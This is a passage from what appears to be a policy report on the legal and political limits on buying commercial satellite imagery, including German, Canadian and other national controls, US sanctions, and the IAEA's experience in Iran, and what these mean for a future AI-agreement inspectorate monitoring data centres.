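The request also asked Planet to add to restrictions it had already begun to impose. Planet had introduced two delays, which it said were voluntary, and had told customers that its images could endanger people, so it would have been awkward to argue a month later that the same images were safe to sell.

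Complying was easy, too. Planet supplies many customers through an online platform, so it can hide images of a region without changing anything on the satellites or cancelling orders one by one. Its contract had warned customers about interruptions of this kind. There was no obvious financial penalty either. Alta Grove (2026) reported that Planet's revenue rose 42 per cent in its first quarter, which ran from February to April and included the first eight weeks of restrictions. However, many customers pay by the year, so the loss of any who left because of the blackout might not show up in the figures until later.

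For the government, a request had several advantages over a directive. It didn't need a cabinet secretary's decision, and it didn't have to be limited to the smallest area and the shortest period. An indefinite restriction on such a large region would have been hard to justify under that limit. A request could also cover Tier 1 operators, and nobody had to sign it. The public still doesn't know which official or department made the request in April.

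The request was also harder to challenge in court than an order would have been. American law lets officials persuade a company to withhold something, but not coerce it. The Supreme Court confirmed this in 2024 in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo*, a case about a regulator accused of pressing insurers to drop the NRA. A newspaper suing over the missing images would have had to show that the government had done more than ask. Planet's email would have helped the newspaper prove that there was a request, but the word "voluntarily" would have supported a government claim that it had not coerced the company.

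An operator can refuse a government request, or comply and then stop complying later. Planet reopened its archives in July, while its customers still faced other restrictions, but it is unclear whether the government had agreed. A directive would have bound the company until the government lifted it.

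## Do suppliers outside the United States free the buyer from state control?

After Planet stopped releasing images of the Middle East in 2026, its customers could still buy pictures of the region from European and Asian satellites. Most of these satellites have no American licence, so Washington can't give their operators a limited-operations directive. But the operators' own governments can usually stop a sale for much the same reasons. An inspectorate that buys abroad exchanges one government's control for another's. That helps if the supplier's government has no interest in the site, but much less if it is a close ally of the state that wants the site hidden.

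### How does Germany check a request?

Germany's rules are unusually precise. Under the Bundestag's *Satellite Data Security Act* (2007), a company needs one licence to operate a "high-grade" satellite and another to distribute its data. The Act applies to German companies, foreign companies with their head office in Germany, and any satellite commanded from German territory. The economics ministry's *Satellitendatensicherheitsverordnung* (2008), an ordinance, sets the technical limits. An optical satellite is high-grade if it can take images at a resolution of 2.5 m or finer, and a radar satellite if it can do so at 3 m or finer. The best-known commercial example is TerraSAR-X, a radar satellite whose images Airbus sells.

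Before the Act, German officials repeatedly blocked individual sales, sometimes informally, and companies couldn't predict which ones. Germany's space agency, DLR (2021), lists "creating legal certainty" among the Act's purposes. The seller now checks every request itself, and the ordinance may not leave it any discretion. If the customer is not a German authority, the check amounts to these questions, and the seller can stop at the first one that settles the matter:

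1. Will the data go to a ground station in one of 22 listed countries, which include China, Iran and Russia? If so, the request is sensitive, unless NATO, the EU or a friendly government runs the station.
2. Are the data thermal infrared, or do they come from a sensor with a very large number of colour bands? If so, the request is sensitive.
3. Is the image coarser than 2.5 m, or does it show Antarctica or the far Arctic? If so, the request is not sensitive.
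4. Does the image show one of 26 listed territories? If so, the request is sensitive.
5. Is the customer a security authority of NATO, the EU, one of their members, Australia, Japan, New Zealand or Switzerland, or someone buying for such an authority? If so, the request is not sensitive.
6. Will the customer receive the image five days or more after the satellite took it? If so, the request is not sensitive.
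7. Is the image 1.2 m or finer, or does it contain radar phase information, which analysts can use to measure small movements of the ground? If so, the request is sensitive. Otherwise it isn't.

The seller may still fulfil a sensitive request, but only with a permit from the Federal Office for Economic Affairs and Export Control (BAFA).

If an inspectorate orders a 1 m radar image of a data centre in Texas, the seller needs a permit to deliver it after two days, but not if it waits until the fifth day. BAFA has up to a month to decide, so waiting will often be quicker than applying. For most of the world, then, the German law works as a five-day delay on detailed images, which would matter only if the inspectorate had to react within days.

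Germany treats the listed territories more strictly, because an image of them stays sensitive however old it is. The current list dates from October 2023, when the Bundesministerium für Wirtschaft und Klimaschutz's *Zweite Verordnung zur Änderung der Satellitendatensicherheitsverordnung* (2023) replaced the earlier one. It includes Israel and the Palestinian territories, Ukraine, Iraq, Lebanon and Syria, but not the United States, China, the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia or Iran. The 2023 changes took effect the day after publication, so Germany could add a country quickly if the economics, defence, foreign and interior ministries agreed. It would have to publish the new list, so an inspectorate would at least know why its orders had stopped.

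Thermal images could be a bigger problem for an AI inspectorate. A running data centre gives off a lot of heat, so a sufficiently detailed thermal image might show whether a finished building is in use. Every request for thermal data from a high-grade German satellite is sensitive, regardless of the place, the customer or the age of the image.

BAFA must grant a permit unless the sale would endanger Germany's vital security interests, disturb "the peaceful co-existence of nations" or seriously harm foreign relations. An inspectorate could argue that checking an arms-control or AI agreement serves peaceful coexistence, but the Act gives it no special status. NATO and the EU's security authorities can get fresh images of most places without a permit, but an inspectorate can't. It could avoid the permit by buying on behalf of a national security authority, but it would have to promise to use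 the images only to supply that authority, which would defeat the purpose of an independent body.

A collective permit would suit the inspectorate better. BAFA can issue one for repeated requests of the same kind from the same customer, for up to three years, though it can revoke the permit at any time. An inspectorate that expected to need fresh images would have reason to ask its German supplier to apply for a collective permit before a crisis.

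The Act also makes orders less confidential. The seller has to record who asked for the image, who is expected to handle it and where those people live. It keeps the records for at least five years, and BAFA may inspect them. Under certain conditions, BAFA can pass personal data and business secrets to other authorities, including the foreign intelligence service. An inspectorate that bought from a German company to keep its suspicions from governments could therefore still reveal them to the German government.

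German law also requires operators and sellers to serve the German government first in some emergencies, such as an attack by another state on a NATO member or danger to German troops or diplomats abroad. The government pays the average market price, and other customers can still buy any remaining capacity.

Planet Labs, which has its European headquarters in Berlin, wants Germany to loosen these rules. Its lobbying paper *Satelliten-Lizenzierung in Deutschland* (July 2026) proposes moving the threshold for a high-grade satellite from 2.5 m to 25 cm and replacing the check on each request with a blacklist of customers whom the government considers a threat. An inspectorate could then get fresh images without a permit as long as it stayed off the blacklist.

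### What can Canadian ministers order?

Canada's *Remote Sensing Space Systems Act* (2005) gives ministers more freedom and customers less warning. Anyone operating an imaging satellite from Canada, and any Canadian citizen or company operating one abroad, needs a licence from the Minister of Foreign Affairs. This requirement applies whatever the satellite's resolution.

Canada wrote its remote sensing law because of RADARSAT-2, a radar satellite that the Canadian Space Agency and the company MDA proposed to fund together and run commercially. In *Drafting Legislation to Regulate Commercial Remote Sensing Satellites*, Mann (2006), a Canadian official, explains that the government first announced a 20-point policy reserving the right to use shutter control and to get images before other customers. The Act then made both powers law.

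Section 14 gives two ministers shutter control. The Minister of Foreign Affairs can order an operator to interrupt or restrict any service if there are reasonable grounds to believe that continuing it would harm Canada's international relations or breach its international obligations. The Minister of National Defence can do the same to defend Canada or protect its forces.

If an inspectorate were buying Canadian radar images of an American data centre and the US government complained, Canada's Minister of Foreign Affairs could order the satellite operator to stop supplying images of the site for 60 days because the sales were damaging relations with the United States. The order could take effect as soon as the operator received it. The operator would have at least 15 days to object but would have to obey in the meantime. The minister could also forbid anyone to disclose the content of the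 order, except where the law required disclosure or the order could not be carried out without it, so the inspectorate might be refused the images without being told why.

The order must state how long it lasts, but the Act sets no maximum. Unlike the American procedure, the Act also does not require the minister to choose the smallest area and the shortest period. On paper, a Canadian operator is therefore at least as exposed to state control as an American one in Tier 2 or 3.

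Section 15, on priority access, lets the same two ministers and the Minister of Public Safety order an operator to provide images to the Canadian government, the federal police or the security intelligence service. The order sets the period and can specify the priority. Unlike the German rule, section 15 doesn't require an emergency. A minister only needs reasonable grounds to believe that the service is "desirable" for purposes such as the conduct of international relations.

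Ministers can also restrict a single customer. A licence may require the minister's approval before the operator supplies certain people, or a contract that limits how they use the images. The minister can change these conditions with immediate effect, so Canada could cut off an inspectorate without interrupting anyone else's supply.

Canadian operators, like American ones, must make raw data and basic images of a country's territory available to its government on reasonable terms. This rule does not let an inspected state block a sale to the inspectorate, but it may let the state study the same pictures that the inspectorate is using against it.

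The Minister of Foreign Affairs can, however, exempt a person or a class of data from any provision of the Act if satisfied that this won't harm Canada's security, defence or foreign relations. Canada could use this power to give an inspectorate a more secure supply of imagery, though nothing obliges it to. The Act has also been stable. Parliament last amended it in 2007, and Space Strategies Consulting's *2022 Independent Review of the Remote Sensing Space Systems Act* (2022) had not led to any amendment by June 2026.

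### Controls in France, Japan, Israel, South Korea and India

France matters most to a buyer because Airbus sells Pléiades Neo images from there. Under the 2008 law on space operations, the state supervises companies that task high-resolution satellites or receive their data. The General Secretariat for Defence and National Security, which reports to the Prime Minister, can restrict their work at any time to protect defence, foreign policy or France's international commitments. It can act far more flexibly than Germany's BAFA, and customers have no checklist for predicting its decisions.

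Under a 2016 law, Japan's Prime Minister can forbid the supply of satellite data, within a stated scope and period, if its use could harm international peace and security. Companies may generally give the most detailed data only to government-certified users or listed public bodies, so an inspectorate would probably have to apply for certification.

Israel appears to treat the sale of detailed images as a defence export, so its Ministry of Defence decides whether a sale can go ahead. An inspectorate watching a site in Israel, or in a country that Israel wanted to please, could hardly rely on an Israeli operator.

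In South Korea and India, the state owns many of the satellites. A South Korean government institute runs the KOMPSAT satellites, so the government can restrict them as their owner, without a licence condition. *The Contents of SatDSiG and Its Implications for Korea* (2019) examined the German Act for lessons for South Korea as the country began to export KOMPSAT images. India regulates private operators mainly through government policy and an authorisation agency called IN-SPACe.

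The table compares these controls and gives the finest image resolution on sale. The French, Israeli and Chinese figures come from Planet Labs, and the others are the best that the operators advertise. The radar figures aren't directly comparable with the optical ones.

| Country | Who decides | What can stop a sale | Finest images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | BAFA, using a published test | A sensitive request without a permit | About 0.25 m, radar (TerraSAR-X) |
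| Canada | Ministers of Foreign Affairs and National Defence | Harm to foreign relations, international obligations, defence or the armed forces | About 1 m, radar (RADARSAT-2) |
| France | General Secretariat for Defence and National Security | Harm to defence, foreign policy or international commitments | 0.3 m, optical (Pléiades Neo) |
| Japan | Prime Minister | Harm to international peace and security | About 0.25 m, radar (Synspective) |
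| Israel | Ministry of Defence | Refusal of an export licence | 0.3 m, optical (EROS C) |
| South Korea | The government, as owner of KOMPSAT | A decision by the owner | About 0.25 m, optical (the privately owned SpaceEye-T) |
| India | IN-SPACe, or the government for its own satellites | Refusal of authorisation, or a decision by the owner | 0.25 m, optical (Cartosat-3), with limited access |
| China | State agencies, with no clear public procedure | Unclear | 0.3 m, optical (Jilin-1 and Beijing-3N) |

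None of these countries appears to treat an international inspectorate better than it treats a private company. An inspectorate that wanted better treatment would have to negotiate with each government.

### Who controls Chinese companies?

Outsiders know much less about how China controls its operators. Companies need approval from state agencies to launch and run satellites, and some are partly owned by public bodies. Chang Guang, which operates the Jilin-1 satellites, grew out of a state research institute, and the Jilin provincial government is one of its investors. The Chinese government doesn't seem to publish anything like the German test, so a foreign customer can't predict which images it might block.

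China's leaders could probably stop a sale with a phone call, but that doesn't mean they direct every one. In 2026, Washington accused Chang Guang and another company of activities to which China's foreign ministry denied any state links, according to the China in Space newsletter article *U.S. Sanctions Three Chinese Space Firms Over Alleged Iran Ties*. Outsiders can't verify this denial.

An order placed with a Chinese company may not stay confidential either, because China's 2017 intelligence law requires organisations to support state intelligence work. The risk is similar to the one in Germany, except that China has no published limits on who may see the records.

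Chinese operators are most useful to an AI inspectorate because they photograph American sites. On 1 June 2026, Chang Guang posted detailed pictures of the headquarters of Apple and the chip designer Nvidia on social media. Zhang (2026), in *Chinese satellite company releases images of Nvidia, Apple HQs*, reported that the company called this "routine satellite news" and said that Jilin-1 images were publicly available. The same satellites could also photograph American data centres. They would probably be less useful for sites in China, where the government's power over the company would matter most.

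### How does American law reach foreign sellers?

Some sellers that look foreign are partly American. A foreign group with an American subsidiary may place some of its satellites under a US licence. Columbia Journalism Review counts Satellogic, which started in Argentina, and ICEYE among the smaller US providers. A buyer that wants to avoid American control has to find out which company holds each satellite's licence, because the brand name may not show it.

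The United States can also influence foreign satellites through export controls on their parts. If a satellite contains certain American components, its builder needs US permission to export them, which can come with conditions on who may own or use the finished satellite. MDA first chose an American company to supply the body of RADARSAT-2, but US approval was slow, so MDA switched to an Italian supplier. European manufacturers have since advertised satellites without controlled American parts to avoid needing US approval.

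Export controls are a poor way to block a particular image. Once a foreign satellite is in orbit, the US government can't take back the American parts in it. It can refuse to allow exports of parts for ground equipment repairs or for the next satellite, so the threat works slowly and mostly on companies that plan to buy American parts again.

Sanctions work faster. They freeze the target's property in the United States and forbid Americans to deal with the target. The United States can also threaten secondary sanctions, which punish foreigners who deal with the target. According to Steptoe's *Sanctions Update* (2026), Secretary of State Marco Rubio threatened on 5 May to use them against foreign banks and businesses that help Iran.

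### The sanctions of May 2026

Three days later, the United States sanctioned three Chinese companies over images of its forces in the Middle East. The Department of State's *Disrupting Iran’s Overseas Military Procurement Networks* (2026) made a different accusation against each:

- The Earth Eye had supplied satellite images to Iran during the war.
- Chang Guang had photographed American and allied military sites in response to Iranian requests. It had also previously given images to the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen, for attacks on American forces.
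- MizarVision had published images showing American military activity.

The legal basis was Executive Order 13949, which allows sanctions on anyone who gives Iran services or other help related to conventional weapons. The US government treated satellite images as such help. Chang Guang had already been under US sanctions since December 2023.

The case against The Earth Eye had the most public detail. China in Space recounts a Financial Times report on leaked documents from the aerospace force of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. According to the documents, the force gained access to the satellite TEE-01B in September 2024, three months after its launch, and asked The Earth Eye to collect images with it. Chang Guang had built the satellite. The report also accused Emposat, a Chinese company that runs ground stations, of sending commands to the satellite and receiving its data. Emposat said it knew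 of no Iranian or military users, and the United States did not sanction Emposat in May.

MizarVision's case is more troubling for anyone who publishes satellite images. In its description of the case, the State Department accuses the company of publishing pictures and doesn't mention a private sale to Iran, though the legal finding was that the company had provided assistance to Iran. The company also used images from Western satellites, according to China in Space. A government could have used MizarVision's pictures for targeting, but it could have used similar pictures in a newspaper the same way. The United States would be very unlikely to sanction an international inspectorate on such grounds, but the inspectorate's suppliers might still worry if it planned to publish images of a data centre next to a military base.

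The sanctions don't seem to have changed the companies' behaviour much. China in Space reported two days later that Chang Guang and MizarVision were communicating with the public as if nothing had happened, and Chang Guang posted its Silicon Valley pictures within a month. Since 2021, China has had rules that let it tell its companies to ignore foreign sanctions it considers unjustified. The companies had also probably already lost most of their American business. Losing foreign banks, insurers and launch customers would hurt more, but that damage takes longer to appear.

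### Could an inspectorate buy from a sanctioned company?

An international inspectorate based in, say, Geneva or Vienna would not be an American company, and US law would not directly forbid it to buy from Chang Guang. United Nations sanctions could block the purchase, because member states have to carry them out. The United States imposed the May sanctions on its own, although the State Department cited UN resolutions on Iran to justify them.

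American law could still obstruct the purchase in three ways. A payment in dollars normally passes through an American bank, which would have to block it. An American employee who approved the contract could be breaking the law, even while working abroad. A European bank or cloud provider with business in the United States might refuse to take part for fear of secondary sanctions. Paying in another currency and keeping American staff away from the contract would solve the first two problems, but the third depends on how cautious other companies are.

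Many American sanctions programmes have a standing exemption for the official business of the United Nations and related bodies such as the IAEA. Such an exemption might cover an AI inspectorate inside the UN system. If states set up the inspectorate separately, the United States would have to add it to the list of exempt bodies or issue it a licence, and Washington could refuse when it most wanted to keep the images from the inspectorate.

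It would be simpler to buy from a Chinese company that isn't under sanctions. One candidate is the operator of the Beijing-3N satellite, which Planet Labs lists as a source of 0.3 m images. That operator was not among the three companies that the United States sanctioned in May. (The same list names the American reseller Apollo Mapping as a source of Jilin-1 images, but Apollo Mapping can't legally buy new ones from Chang Guang without a US licence to do so.) Washington could sanction the Beijing-3N operator too, so the inspectorate shouldn't count on it as a permanent supplier.

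The political difficulties are greater than the legal ones. The United States would probably belong to the inspectorate and might pay much of its budget. Members of Congress would object to any of that money going to a company accused of helping Iran attack American troops. If the inspectorate used Chang Guang's images to accuse the United States of hiding a data centre, American officials would say that a company with links to the Chinese state had supplied the evidence.

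That objection would have some merit, but the inspectorate could answer it by checking the pictures against another source, as the Washington Post did with Iran's images. It might also avoid paying Chang Guang by using images the company publishes, but then Chang Guang would choose which places and dates they showed.

### Do competitors undercut a restriction or join it?

In one view, which also underlies the American tiers, competition has made national control futile because customers can buy from foreign sellers. The events of 2026 partly support this. Journalists replaced some of Planet's images with foreign ones, and Chinese companies published pictures of American bases. Some experts told Columbia Journalism Review that the blackout could permanently move business to sellers outside the United States.

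German law partly reflects this argument. Under the Act, when the economics ministry sets the test for sensitive requests, it must consider whether customers can get comparable data on international markets. But it must also consider Germany's commitments to other NATO and EU members, which could favour restriction even if China were selling the same images.

The opposing view is that allied governments restrict imagery together. In June 2000, Canada and the United States agreed to control their commercial imaging satellites in comparable ways. France stopped Spot Image from selling pictures of Afghanistan in 2001. Even Copernicus delayed some images at Washington's request in 2026. Planet Labs says one advantage of its proposed blacklist is that Germany could easily fit it into a Europe-wide restriction on satellite images during a crisis.

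Airbus's conduct in 2026 doesn't clearly support either view. It kept selling at least some images, so France had not imposed anything like Planet's blackout. But a spokesperson would not discuss the company's policy for the region, and told Columbia Journalism Review only that "We strictly comply with all applicable sanctions, export controls, and international regulatory frameworks." Airbus may have withheld images of particular bases without announcing it, and a few successful purchases can't rule that out.

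Resellers can also be state-owned. In 2025, Airbus sold Up42, the Berlin reseller that some researchers used, to a company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund. There is no sign that this affected what Up42 sold during the war, but an inspectorate watching a Saudi data centre might prefer to order elsewhere.

The difference between 2001 and 2026 may be that France joined the war in Afghanistan, while the United States and Israel began the war with Iran. A government has a stronger reason to restrict its companies when its own troops are at risk. Two cases are weak evidence, but if the pattern holds, a joint restriction is less likely to affect an inspectorate watching a data centre in peacetime than a journalist covering a war.

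But AI sites could give governments a different reason to cooperate. France, Japan, South Korea and the United States all have data centres that they would want to protect from saboteurs and spies. Each might agree to limit detailed images of the others' sites if they did the same for its own. They could present these limits as ordinary protection of infrastructure, and the limits might last for years instead of ending when a war does.

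China would have little reason to join an arrangement to withhold images of American sites, and American companies would have little reason to stop selling images of Chinese ones. This rivalry would protect an inspectorate that could buy from both countries. The protection would be weaker for a site in the Gulf, where the host government has good relations with Washington and Beijing and could ask both to withhold images.

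## How do international inspectorates buy images now, and have they any right to them?

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons, has bought commercial satellite images for more than twenty years. It is the closest existing model for an AI inspectorate that buys its own images. In Iran in 2025 and 2026, these images became the agency's main way to observe sites that its inspectors couldn't enter. But it buys them as an ordinary customer, and no law obliges anyone to sell to it. Where rules do give anyone a claim to images, the claim belongs to the state that was photographed.

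### How did the IAEA come to buy images?

Before companies sold detailed images, the IAEA depended on what governments chose to show it. In February 1993, American officials showed its Board of Governors, the member states that oversee it, spy satellite pictures of the North Korean nuclear centre at Yongbyon. The pictures supported the agency's suspicion that North Korea was hiding nuclear waste at two sites there. The agency demanded to inspect both, but North Korea refused, arguing partly that the agency was relying on a hostile country's intelligence. The IAEA had no pictures of its own to offer in reply.

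Ikonos and its competitors gave the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) an alternative source of satellite images. The IAEA's satellite imagery unit started work in 2002, according to the agency's *D&IS Programme for Nuclear Verification 2022–2023*, which sets out the help it wants from member states.

The IAEA's Statute and its standard agreements with states don't mention satellite images. The agency relies instead on its general power to sign contracts and its task of verifying that states' declarations about their nuclear material are correct and complete. After inspectors missed a secret weapons programme in Iraq, the Board accepted in the 1990s that the agency could draw on a much wider range of information. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) lists commercial satellite imagery among the agency's sources, alongside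 trade information.

The agency therefore doesn't need Iran's consent to buy a picture of an Iranian site, but it can't oblige anyone to supply one. Even for information that governments hold, the Statute provides only that members "should" share what they judge helpful.

### What does it buy, and who pays?

The IAEA acquired 1,768 commercial satellite images in 2023, or nearly five a day. That is more than one image for every two of the 3,136 inspections and other field verifications it carried out that year. It is unclear how many companies or satellites the images came from.

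The agency is probably a small customer. Airbus charged journalists in the low hundreds of dollars per image. At $300 each, the agency's images for the year would have cost about $530,000. New images and wider usage rights cost more, but even at ten times that total, the agency would matter far less to a company like Maxar than the US government does.

In its 2022–2023 programme, the IAEA said it bought images from "selected suppliers" under purchase agreements. It wanted a wider variety of images, including some from other types of sensor and some taken before 2000 by satellites no longer in use, and software to search many suppliers' archives at once. It also wanted thermal images, because most industrial processes give off heat, but those on sale at the time were too coarse to be of much use.

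By 2025 the IAEA was also using radar images, satellites that revisit a site often, and online streaming, which lets its analysts choose pictures directly from a supplier's catalogue. A supplier can withdraw streamed images that the agency has viewed but not saved, as Planet seems to have done to its customers in April 2026.

The IAEA also depends on its members for money. Its regular budget covers core work such as inspections, but improvements rely heavily on voluntary contributions. The IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026) lists the use of new kinds of satellite data among 17 top priorities that need outside support. The United States, China, Russia, France and Germany all have programmes to provide such support, and all can restrict what their satellite companies sell.

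Member states can help the IAEA by providing imagery, and in 2022 the agency asked them for "any access to satellite imagery or subscription services". A member that pays for a subscription can stop paying, much as the United States suspended Ukraine's access to images in 2025. It is unclear how much of the IAEA's imagery depends on such gifts.

### Can it show the images to its members?

The IAEA doesn't appear to publish its image licences, so outsiders can't tell which pictures it may share with its roughly 180 member states. A standard licence for use inside one organisation probably wouldn't allow it to send copies to those states. The agency's reports on Iran describe in words what its analysts saw, which avoids most licensing problems because a written description doesn't reproduce the image.

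Licences are probably not the only reason the agency says so little. It has to protect confidential information about the states it inspects, and its staff may not want to reveal exactly what they can see. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring and NPT Safeguards Reports* (2026) criticised the agency for reporting little more than a list of damaged sites when far more was publicly known. The institute, an American research group that studies nuclear programmes, also noted that Rafael Grossi, the agency's Director General, had given much more detail about the location of Iran's enriched uranium in interviews than the agency had in its report. If Grossi could discuss those details with journalists, an image licence probably didn't keep them out of the report.

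A member state that doubts an inspectorate's written finding can try to buy the same image. This is an advantage of commercial images over secret ones, but it lasts only while the operator still sells the image. If a government persuades operators to withhold images of a site from everyone except the inspectorate, other states lose an independent way to check the inspectorate's findings.

### How do other UN bodies get their images?

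The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which checks that states do not keep or use chemical weapons, relies mainly on declarations, inspections and samples. Its investigators in Syria used satellite images as supporting evidence. UNOSAT, the UN satellite analysis centre, works mostly for other UN bodies and aid organisations. It buys some images and gets others free. Space agencies and companies donate images after natural disasters under an agreement called the International Charter, but the Charter doesn't cover wars. Many of UNOSAT's maps of the war in Syria credit the US State Department, which supplied the images under the US government's own licence. UNOSAT got these images free, but the US government could have stopped supplying them.

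The Security Council's expert panels, small groups that report on breaches of UN sanctions, combine commercial images with information from governments. The panel on North Korea published satellite pictures of ships and ports, which readers could compare with shipping records. It closed in April 2024, after Russia vetoed the renewal of its mandate. The veto allowed Russia to end the panel without interfering with its images. A group of 11 states, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, later set up a replacement outside the UN. An AI inspectorate that needed regular approval from the Security Council would be exposed to the same kind of veto.

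### What could the IAEA see in Iran?

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and the United States joined on 22 June. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors by the end of the month. They later returned to undamaged sites, but Iran did not let them into the damaged ones. Tariq Rauf, a former head of verification policy at the agency, wrote in *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?* (2025) that the IAEA was monitoring the bombed sites through commercial images and any intelligence that member states provided.

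The most important question was what had happened to 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, a short step from weapons grade. CFJC Today's *UN nuclear watchdog says it’s unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* cites Grossi's warning that this was enough for up to ten bombs. Under the agency's guidelines, inspectors should check such material every month.

Early in 2026, analysts saw vehicles regularly visiting the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored some of its enriched uranium. The IAEA told Iran this in a letter on 6 February and asked to inspect the tunnels as soon as possible. Iran answered the same day that normal inspections were "untenable" under the circumstances. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (27 February 2026) also described activity at the bombed enrichment sites of Natanz and Fordow, but the agency could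 not confirm "the nature and purpose of the activities" without access.

The images had given the agency a specific reason to ask for an inspection, which is probably their most valuable use. They couldn't replace the inspection, because the agency needed to know what was inside the tunnels. Rauf notes that the 60 per cent uranium could fit into 16 or more cylinders, each about 1 m long and 12 cm across. In an image with a GSD of 0.3 m, one cylinder in the open would cover about 1.3 pixels, and a cylinder inside a lorry wouldn't be visible. An AI inspectorate would have the same difficulty with chips leaving a data centre.

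The agency also had to locate a site before it could use satellite images to monitor it. On 12 June 2025, the day before the attacks began, Iran notified it of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. The attacks forced the agency to cancel its first visit, and a year later it still did not know the plant's precise location. More images of Isfahan might have helped narrow the search.

Even uncertain findings can have political effects. Bloomberg Government's *Iran Seen Carrying Out Activity at Bombed Nuclear Sites* (2026) reported that the activity could complicate Iran's talks with the United States, and the war began the next day. There is no sign that the agency's report influenced the decision to attack, but an inspectorate that reports lorries it can't explain can't control what governments conclude from them.

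### Did the 2026 restrictions reach the agency?

No public record appears to show whether Planet's restrictions applied to the IAEA. After the war began on 28 February, the agency again stopped its inspections in Iran but continued to use commercial images to report damage. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), published in June, gives some dates that can be compared with Planet's rules for ordinary customers.

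| When the IAEA saw it | What it saw | Planet's delay for images of Iran |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March | Damage to the entrance buildings of the enrichment plant at Natanz | None |
| 29 March | Severe damage to the heavy water plant at Khondab, which Iran said had been attacked on 27 March | 14 days |
| No date given | Damage to a structure about 350 m from the Bushehr reactor | Unclear |

The Khondab finding is the most informative because the picture must have been no more than about two days old, whereas Planet's ordinary customers couldn't see any images of Iran taken after about 15 March. The agency may have bought the picture from another company, Planet may have exempted the agency from the delay, or a member state may have bought the picture and passed it on. The agency's report describes the imagery as "commercially-available" and doesn't name the seller.

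The IAEA therefore still had some recent images in March, despite the restrictions. It is harder to tell whether it did after 4 April, when Planet agreed to withhold images indefinitely at the US government's request. The last dated finding in the agency's account of the war is the one about Khondab. The account also reports no new activity at the Isfahan tunnels, but this could mean that analysts saw nothing new, that they lacked good images, or that the agency chose not to publish what they saw.

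It is also unclear whether the agency counted as an authorised user. Planet reportedly kept immediate access open for authorised US government users during the March delays, but the IAEA is not part of the US government. The agency could have asked for an exception under the April policy, which Planet called "managed distribution", according to The American Bazaar's *Key Iran war photos withheld by satellite company Planet Labs* (2026). A request to check on enough uranium for ten bombs would seem hard to refuse, but there is no public record that the agency made one.

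Iran was also a favourable case for the inspectorate. The United States wanted the IAEA to find out what had happened to the uranium, so it had good reason to let the agency keep buying images. It may have been less keen for the agency to document damage near a working reactor, but its interests were clearly opposed to Iran's. The IAEA's experience there is therefore weak evidence of how Washington would behave if an AI inspectorate were investigating an American data centre.

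### Do the UN principles give an inspectorate a claim?

The main international text on access to satellite images is a set of 15 principles that the UN General Assembly adopted in 1986. During the negotiations, many developing countries wanted images of their territory to be distributed only with their consent. The United States favoured open distribution and resisted. The compromise gave states access to images of their territory but no veto over distribution.

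Under Principle XII, the sensed state should get the data "on a non-discriminatory basis and on reasonable cost terms" as soon as they are produced. It should also get any available analysis held by states that take part in remote sensing. The principles do not give an international organisation a comparable claim. Under Principle VIII, the UN and its agencies should promote cooperation and technical assistance, but this does not entitle them to any images. Other principles encourage states to share information about environmental harm and natural disasters, chiefly with the countries affected.

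An inspectorate would have difficulty using the principles even if they mentioned inspectorates. They are not a treaty, although some lawyers argue that parts have become binding custom. They also define remote sensing by its purpose, which is to improve natural resource management, land use and environmental protection. Images taken to check an arms-control or AI agreement arguably fall outside that definition.

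Under Principle IV, remote sensing must not harm the legitimate rights and interests of the sensed state, so an inspected state might object that images of its data centres expose trade secrets or help saboteurs. The objection would be weak if the state had joined the agreement, since a state can hardly have a legitimate interest in hiding a violation from the body it agreed should look for one. But it might still persuade a cautious satellite operator to refuse the inspectorate's order for images.

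### Who benefits from the American access rule?

The United States has put a similar right of access into its operators' licences, which it can enforce. Under section 960.8(c) in the eCFR, an operator in any tier must offer a government, on request, the unenhanced data it has collected on that government's territory. It must do so "without delay and on reasonable terms and conditions", unless the law or its licence forbids it.

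The condition covers "the government of any country". An international inspectorate is not a government and has no territory, so it can't make a request under this rule. The general definitions in Part 960 don't help either. They define a "person" as any individual or entity outside the US government, so an international body falls in the same category as a company.

Suppose an inspectorate suspects that a new building in the United Arab Emirates is an undeclared data centre, and orders an image of it from an American operator. Once the operator has photographed the site, the Emirati government can ask for the unenhanced data. The government might have to pay, but the operator couldn't refuse merely because the inspectorate wanted to keep the image private. A promise of exclusivity in the purchase contract wouldn't change this, because a contract is neither a law nor a licence condition.

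The rule doesn't require the operator to reveal who ordered the picture. But a government that regularly asked for all new images of its territory might notice that someone had started to photograph one site every few days. It could then move equipment or prepare an explanation before the inspectorate raised the matter. If the operator refused the inspectorate's order, the inspectorate couldn't use the rule to compel the sale.

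The sensed state's right doesn't require the operator to take a picture it would not otherwise have taken. US sanctions could prevent a government such as Iran's from using the right at all, and a directive to an operator in Tier 2 or 3 could suspend the right.

A cooperative state could use the rule to request images of its own territory and pass them to the inspectorate, if the operator's terms allowed it. This might help a state show that it had nothing to hide. It wouldn't help the inspectorate with a state that was hiding something, because that state would decide which images to request and hand over.

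The rule made sense for its original purpose. It let a country without satellites see what foreigners knew about its crops, minerals or coastline, which made it easier to accept being photographed without consent. For farming or mapping, it does no harm if the sensed state has the same picture as the buyer. An inspection is different because the sensed state may have something to hide from the buyer.

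### Do an inspectorate's privileges bind the seller?

International organisations have legal privileges that ordinary customers lack. The 1946 Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations protects the UN from most lawsuits and its archives from search or seizure. The IAEA has a similar 1959 agreement, and a 1945 US law grants privileges to organisations that the President designates. States would probably give an AI inspectorate comparable protection.

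These privileges create duties for governments and their courts, but they do not require a private company to sign a contract or to keep supplying images if the contract lets it stop.

One provision of the 1946 convention exempts the UN from restrictions on imports and exports of "articles" for its official use. An inspectorate with the same privilege would seem to have only a weak case that a government order blocking the sale of an image to it is a forbidden export restriction. The order would apply to the operator before the inspectorate had acquired anything, and it is doubtful that a right to use a digital picture is an article. A ban on taking the picture wouldn't restrict exports in any ordinary sense.

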